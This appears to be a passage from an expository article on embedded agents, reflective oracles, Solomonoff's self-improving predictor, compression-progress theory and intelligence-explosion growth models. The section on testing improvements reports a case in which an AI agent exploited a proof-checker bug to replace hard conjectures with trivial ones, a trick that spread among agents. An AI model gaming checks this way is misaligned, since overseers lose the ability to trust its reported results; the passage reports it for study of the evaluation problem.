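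An agent of this kind can in principle predict that people will update its code, or that its actions will affect the computer it runs on. Orseau and Ring point out that AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine can't make either prediction. Outsiders could offer a Gödel machine new code with a proof that the code was better, but Orseau and Ring regard this as a restricted form of outside modification.

The definition specifies which initial program would be best, but not how that program should learn or plan. Wyeth and Hutter think it seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions.

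### Reflective oracles

A more modest change to AIXI is to let it predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter studied a variant that does this, but it can fail even in an environment that merely repeats each action back as the reward. For certain incomputable sequences of actions, its forecasts never settle on this rule. Rescaling the forecasts so that their probabilities add up to 1 solves the problem in deterministic environments. Whether this also works in random ones is an open question.

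AIXI is harder to compute than any of the hypotheses in its mixture, so none of them produces the actions it takes. Researchers at MIRI removed this mismatch with the reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that can themselves consult it.

The oracle has to handle programs that do the opposite of what it predicts. Suppose a program uses the oracle to check whether the program's own probability of printing a 1 is above 1/2, then prints a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would answer yes and the program would never print a 1. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would answer no and the program would always print a 1. The only consistent probability is exactly 1/2, where the oracle may answer at random and does so with yes half the time.

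With such an oracle, MIRI's researchers built a version of AIXI that is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. The agent's hypotheses can then include worlds that contain the agent itself. Wyeth and Hutter call this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. At least one reflective oracle is limit computable, so a computer could approximate this agent in the long run. However, more than one oracle meets the conditions, and different oracles give different versions of the agent.

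### Agents that predict themselves as part of the world

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025 by a group mostly from Google that included Hutter, extended this work to worlds with many agents. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that describes the agent and its surroundings together, including how the agent learns. The agent predicts its next action the same way it predicts its next observation, and updates its beliefs on both. It then uses these predictions to plan or to train a policy.

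The main results require a grain of truth, which means that the agent's hypotheses include the universe it is in. Its forecasts then converge to the true probabilities, even if the other agents keep learning. The group also proves that several such agents end up in an approximate equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that nobody has tried, such as dropping the anvil.

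The agent's beliefs about itself also affect its beliefs about others. Suppose two copies of a program play a game in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that treats its choice as independent of its copy's always expects more points from defecting. An agent that is 90% sure its copy will choose as it does expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. The group proves that a Solomonoff-style prior always leads the agent to expect some similarity of this kind, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description.

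The agent needs a reflective oracle to guarantee a grain of truth while covering all computable universes, so, like AIXI, it can't be built. It also loses nothing by computing more, so faster code still wouldn't help it.

A self-predicting agent could have another reason to change itself. Wyeth's swimmer stayed on the island because it predicted only a 40% chance that it would swim once in the water. If it could first install code that made swimming certain, jumping in would be worth 1 instead of 0.4. Ordinary AIXI has no use for such a commitment, because it always assumes that it will choose the best action later. Nobody has worked out how a self-predicting agent with unlimited computation would evaluate repeated rewrites of itself. Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how the reflective version of AIXI treats recursive self-improvement, and they list this as a research question.

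## Whether better prediction leads to self-improvement

AIXI gains nothing from rewriting itself, partly because it is assumed to have unlimited computing power. A learner with limited computing power can gain a lot, because good predictions reduce the time it spends searching. Ray Solomonoff proposed using some of the saved time to improve the predictor, which would then save even more time.

### A predictor that speeds up its own search

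*The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 2013), which dates from the mid-1980s, begins with a rule for gamblers. If several bets offer the same prize, the cheapest way to win is to start with the bet that has the highest chance of winning per dollar. The rule also works for choosing which method to try first on a problem, with minutes in place of dollars. Suppose method A takes 1 minute and has a 20% chance of working, and method B takes 10 minutes and has a 60% chance. Starting with A takes an average of 9 minutes until one method works or both have failed, compared with 10.4 minutes when starting with B.

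To use the rule, a system has to forecast which methods will work. For each problem, a "planner" in Solomonoff's design estimates the probability that a given method will solve it fastest. The methods include splitting the problem into parts, restating it, and passing it to a routine for algebra. The system also uses the solutions to earlier problems to predict the new solution, and tests the most likely candidates with a form of Levin search. If a solution takes t seconds to test and the predictor gives it probability p, the search finds it in about t/p seconds.

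Compressing the earlier solutions raises p. Solomonoff's later paper *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* gives an example in which the solution takes a millionth of a second to test and has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, so the search would take more than 300 years. If better compression halves the length of the solution's code, its probability rises to 10⁻⁸ and the search takes 100 seconds. Solomonoff thought that existing compressors could speed up the search this way, but by less than their file sizes implied. One had shrunk a file of program code more than sixfold, largely by abbreviating long function names, which doesn't help find new programs.

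After solving a problem, the system spends about the same amount of time compressing the solution into its store of earlier ones. Compression is also a search, for the shortest description the system can find in the time allowed, so the system can use its own predictor to guide it. Solomonoff expected a human operator to do the compressing until the system had learned enough to take over. He saw no paradox in a machine working on a description of part of itself, since the machine doesn't have to be told what the description represents.

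The argument that better prediction leads to self-improvement then has four steps:

1. Finding a better way to learn is a search problem, like finding a proof.
2. A better predictor shortens the search. Each bit it takes off the code for a solution halves the time needed to find it.
3. The system can apply this search to the problem of improving its predictor.
4. Each improvement therefore helps the system find the next one sooner than it otherwise would.

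The argument shows that gains can produce further gains, but not that they will come faster and faster, because the remaining improvements may be harder to find. Suppose the next improvement would take 10 more bits to describe than the last. If the predictor learned enough from the last one to save 12 bits, the next search takes a quarter as long as the previous one, but if it learned only enough to save 8 bits, the search takes four times as long.

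Solomonoff got little of this working. In the mid-1980s, he had written only one program specifically for the system, and it compressed text. In the later paper, having the system improve its own predictor was still part of "Phase 2" of the project.

### What the loop needs besides prediction

Solomonoff's loop also depends on things that a predictor doesn't supply:

- The system needs problems or data that it can still learn from. In Solomonoff's design, a human trainer provides a sequence of problems, each within reach of a system that has solved the earlier ones.
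- It needs a reliable test of success. Solomonoff chose problems that come with one, such as proving a theorem, and he measured compression by the length of the result.
- It needs the power to change how it learns. His system could rewrite the probabilities that guided its search, but the search procedure stayed the same.
- It needs computation for searching, training and running experiments.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, had all of these. It got new data by playing against itself, the rules determined who had won, training could change its neural network's parameters, and DeepMind provided the computers. Like MuZero, it trained the network to predict the moves its search had found, which improved the next search. Genewein and colleagues cite AlphaZero as an example of a system that reached superhuman play without any change to its design.

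AlphaZero shows that the loop can work, but few other tasks have a test as easy to apply and as reliable as the rules of chess. Most systems are also less able to change themselves than AlphaZero was to change its own predictions. The self-rewriting coding agents of 2025 and 2026, for example, could change their tools and instructions but not the language model that did the predicting. Schmidhuber argues that full self-improvement will also require hardware that improves itself in the physical world.

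### Choosing what to learn next

In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) say that one of the bottlenecks on the way to self-improving systems is choosing what to learn from. They describe a system that alternates between learning and generating new data or tasks for itself. If the data is poorly chosen, the system may train on noise or on what it has already learned, and a language model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered output gets worse.

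Compression progress, the reward in Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity, doesn't directly solve this problem, because the system needs to know where progress is likely before it trains on the data, but can measure progress only afterward. It could learn to predict progress, but each example would require a round of training, and it would be hard to tell which data in a large batch had helped. Where progress is likely also changes as the system learns. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ask how much a system can infer from its past progress on the same data.

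In a 1984 note, Solomonoff also wondered how likely he was to compress something further in the next t seconds if he had already spent T seconds trying without success. One of his guesses was t/T, which would give someone who had searched in vain for 100 hours a 1% chance in the next hour. His widow, Grace Solomonoff, quotes the note in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*.

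Herrmann and Schmidhuber answer with a profile that gives, for each amount of computing time, the length of the shortest program that can print the data within that time. For a million digits of pi, this length drops sharply once there is enough time to calculate the digits instead of printing a stored copy. Each drop represents a breakthrough in compression, and the question is whether another will follow.

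To get results that don't depend on a particular computer, they measure effort in bits. An effort of k bits is the longest time that any program of k bits can run before it stops. This time grows faster than any program can compute, so a few extra bits of effort can mean an unimaginably longer run. The stagnation length, s, is the number of bits of effort since the last drop. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that, under two of the three priors they consider, the chance of a further drop is roughly

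2^−s.

The result comes from counting strings. Suppose the shortest description so far has 1,000 bits and the last drop came at an effort of 200 bits. Then about 200 bits of the description describe a pattern, and the other 800 are random detail. Changing the detail gives about 2^800 strings with the same profile and no further drop. If a string has another drop at an effort of 210 bits or more, its pattern takes up at least 210 bits of a description shorter than 1,000 bits. That leaves fewer than 790 bits of detail, so there are at most about 2^790 such strings, or one for every 1,024 with no further drop.

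The formula omits terms that grow with the logarithm of the data's length. For a string of a million bits, that logarithm is about 20, and the error in the exponent could be a multiple of it. The formula is therefore informative only about long periods of stagnation.

The three priors reflect different assumptions about where the data come from. The first, the length prior, gives all strings of the same length the same probability. The second is Solomonoff's algorithmic prior, and the third is Schmidhuber's Speed Prior. The table compares them when the present description is 100 bits longer than the effort already spent, which leaves room to save up to about 100 bits. The relative figures are scaled so that the length prior's figure is 1.

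| Prior | Relative chance of a further drop | Average saving if there is one | Relative expected progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 2 bits | 1 |
| Algorithmic | 99 | 50 bits | 2,475 |
| Speed | about 0 | 50 bits | about 0 |

Under the length prior, each extra bit of saving is half as likely as the one before, because half as many strings allow it, so the average saving is only 2 bits. Under the algorithmic prior, half as many strings allow each extra bit, but each of those strings is twice as probable, so every saving from 1 bit to about 99 is roughly equally likely and the average is 50. The chance of a drop still halves with each bit of stagnation under both priors, so about seven more bits of stagnation cancel the algorithmic prior's 99-fold advantage.

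Under the Speed Prior, the system should expect no further progress, because any program it hasn't yet found would have to run for so long that the prior gives it almost no weight. Herrmann and Schmidhuber attribute this partly to the extreme running times in their theory.

They tested the theory with running times that a computer can manage. They ran every program up to a certain length on three simple systems, each capable of universal computation in principle, and limited each program to 100,000 steps. They ran about 120 million programs on 2-tag systems, which repeatedly remove symbols from one end of a string and add others to the opposite end. For Rule 110, which updates a row of cells according to their neighbours, the programs were 34 million starting patterns. They also ran 2.3 billion programs in Brainfuck, a language with eight instructions, of which they used seven.

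For each output that several programs produced, Herrmann and Schmidhuber recorded how the shortest program's length fell as the time limit rose. In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last drop, the less progress remained on average. Recent progress was an especially good sign of further progress under the algorithmic prior. Under the Speed Prior, the prospects for further progress were better than in the theory, particularly for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

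This gives a system a principled reason to abandon a task that has stopped yielding progress. Many methods choose the task with the largest recent progress, whereas in the theory the size of past drops matters much less than how recent the last one was. But the experiments searched all short programs exhaustively. Herrmann and Schmidhuber assume that a well-designed learner will stay close to the best possible profile, and they didn't test this on neural networks.

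The result is less helpful for choosing new tasks, because a task that nobody has started has no record of progress. A system would have to judge it by its content. Herrmann and Schmidhuber grant that experience can help here, for example by teaching the system to expect that a mathematical proof will reward further study more than noise will. They also suspect that in subjects such as biology or the weather, a long history of steady discovery makes further discovery more likely, which none of their three priors reflects. So the bottleneck remains, but part of it is now a prediction problem, which a better predictor might help to solve.

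### Testing whether a change helped

A system that chooses its tasks well still needs a way to measure whether it is getting better at them. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement. Any fixed set of tests becomes too easy as systems improve, and a system under strong pressure to score well will exploit flaws in the tests. People can't write and grade new tests fast enough, and they can't check superhuman work by comparing it with their own.

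One reported case comes from mathematics, where success should be easy to verify. Researchers asked a group of AI agents to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference and used a program to check the proofs. When the problems became difficult, one agent found a bug that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. If the group had trained on its successes, it would have learned to exploit the bug.

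Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways to produce tests faster. In the first, AI systems could generate tests automatically, for instance by competing against each other or compressing large amounts of varied data. The size of a compressed file is hard to dispute, but it measures only prediction. The second is to judge systems by open-ended goals such as scientific progress. Such goals are closer to what people want from a self-improving system, but the results arrive slowly and are hard to attribute to any one change.

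A researcher can run fewer experiments by judging in advance which ideas are worth trying. Suppose one proposal in ten would work and each takes a week to test. Testing them in random order takes ten weeks per success on average. Discarding half of the bad proposals and none of the good ones before testing would reduce this to five and a half weeks. Genewein and colleagues think that more capable AI systems may need fewer experiments because they form better hypotheses.

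Judging proposals is a form of prediction, so a better predictor might do it well. But it would have to learn from the results of earlier proposals, and those results are only as reliable as the tests that produced them. If a bug in the tests lets some proposals score well without working, an accurate predictor of scores will rate those proposals highly.

### Whether the loop is already running

People can supply whatever judgement a model lacks, so AI can speed up AI research long before it can do the whole job. Genewein and colleagues report that it already does to some degree. Models help researchers write code, plan experiments and analyse the results, and automated methods search for better network designs and training settings. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to guide a search through possible programs, and it has found faster ways to multiply matrices, an operation that neural networks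 use constantly.

AI systems therefore help improve their successors, but Genewein and colleagues regard such help as a weak form of recursive improvement, which still depends on people. If AI assistance doubles the speed of research but then adds no further speed-up, progress is faster but steady. Progress accelerates only if each new generation of models speeds up research further.

It is also unclear how much of this help comes from better prediction. Every leading language model is first trained to predict text, and it could not assist with research without what it learns in this stage, called pretraining. But Genewein and colleagues report that, over the past year, later stages of training such as reinforcement learning have begun to use as much computation as pretraining, or more. Models also now reason at length before they answer, and they can run code and search for information.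 Any of these changes could make a model a better research assistant without making it better at predicting text.

The coding agents that rewrite themselves suggest that self-improvement has more than one cause. They improved a great deal through better tools while the model stayed fixed, and improved again when a newer model was swapped in. But the newer model differed in its later training as well as in its predictions. To separate these causes, a developer could give several base models with different code lengths the same later training and tools, and measure how much each one speeds up research. Until someone does this, AI's contributions to research show that AI can help improve AI, but they are weak evidence that better prediction alone would be enough.

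### Solomonoff's growth model

Solomonoff also worked out what would happen once machines could do research as well as people. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, starts at the point where the artificial researchers a modest budget can buy begin to add to the human community of computer scientists. His model has two equations:

dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

Here c is the size of the whole community, human and artificial, and x is computing power per dollar. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, scaled so that 1 would buy the equivalent of the human community in a year at the starting price. Solomonoff sets A at about 0.173, so that a community of constant size 1 would double computing power per dollar every four years.

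More researchers make computers cheaper faster, and cheaper computers buy more researchers. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Because c appears squared, it grows faster than exponentially and becomes infinite after a finite time. This takes less than five years if R is 1, about 11 years if R is 0.1, and a little over 21 years if R is 0.01, so cutting the budget to a hundredth adds less than 17 years. Most of the growth comes late. With R at 0.1, the community takes almost ten years to grow tenfold, one more year to reach 100 times its original size, and about six more weeks to become infinite.

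Solomonoff didn't expect an infinite community. He noted that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold, and that continued falls in the cost of computing would depend on technologies nobody had yet discovered. Still, he thought the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He compared the result to a century of inventions, from the automobile to the digital computer, arriving in one year.

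The model assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, however much they have already discovered. In practice, research tends to get harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that improving computer chips at the historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s.

A small change to Solomonoff's equations accounts for research getting harder. Suppose that keeping the same pace takes g times as many researchers for each successive doubling of computing power per dollar. In Solomonoff's model, g is 1. The community still becomes infinite in a finite time if g is less than 2. It grows exponentially if g is exactly 2, and more slowly if g is greater. If the 18-fold increase in researchers covered about 20 doublings, g was only about 1.15. On those figures, harder research would delay the explosion but not prevent it.

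However, both versions leave out the time that experiments and manufacturing take. Genewein and colleagues point out that even digital researchers have to wait for the results of larger and larger experiments, and that a new chip needs a factory. If these delays can't shrink below a certain length, growth can't keep accelerating as the equations imply. In an afterthought, Solomonoff gave a reason why growth might instead be faster. He thought one large machine would achieve far more than the same computing power divided among separate researchers, because its parts could share all their information.

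Solomonoff's model starts with machines that can already do research and treats any further computing power as more researchers. It doesn't include prediction. Buying a thousand copies of a fast predictor may not add a thousand researchers if the predictor still can't tell a promising proposal from a poor one.

### Faster thinking and greater intelligence

A community that grows or speeds up doesn't necessarily become more intelligent. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes an explosion in speed from an explosion in intelligence. If a computer simulates an agent and its whole world, doubling the computer's speed changes nothing for the agent, because its surroundings speed up too. If only the agent speeds up, it can think for longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions. But Hutter suspects a limit to how much extra thought can extract from a fixed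 amount of information. A faster computer would not help an agent predict a fair coin, for example.

Intelligence as Hutter defines it also has an upper limit, since no agent can have a higher Legg–Hutter score than AIXI. He uses games to illustrate the effect of such a limit. A noughts and crosses player that never makes a mistake can become faster but not better, while chess programs can keep improving because perfect play is out of reach.

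Whether such an improvement looks like an explosion can depend on the scale. Suppose perfect chess scores 1, and a program's score rises steadily from zero by 0.1 a year. Someone could report the same play as 1/(1 − score), which is 2 after five years, 10 after nine years and 100 after 9.9 years, and becomes infinite at the end of the tenth. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, but he adds that a tiny advantage could still decide which of two competing agents survives. Similarly, in Solomonoff's search, shortening a solution's code by one bit is a small gain in compression but halves the time needed to find the solution.

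The upper limit doesn't rule out a rapid rise from the human level, because nobody knows how far humans are below that limit. Hutter doubts that they are close to it, though he can't exclude the possibility. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more than worms, and he sees no good reason for the sequence to end with us. He expects that machines could outperform people across a wider range of problems, but leaves open whether this would count as an intelligence explosion.

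Hutter is more sceptical about self-improvement on a fixed set of computers, where he thinks an explosion "seems implausible" even if the algorithms get better. He offers little argument for this, and algorithms have since improved a lot. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year over the past decade. At that rate, five years of better algorithms have the same effect as about 243 times the hardware. But researchers found those algorithms while their supply of computers was growing quickly, and they used the new machines to test their ideas, so the trend doesn't show how far a system could improve itself on a fixed set of computers.
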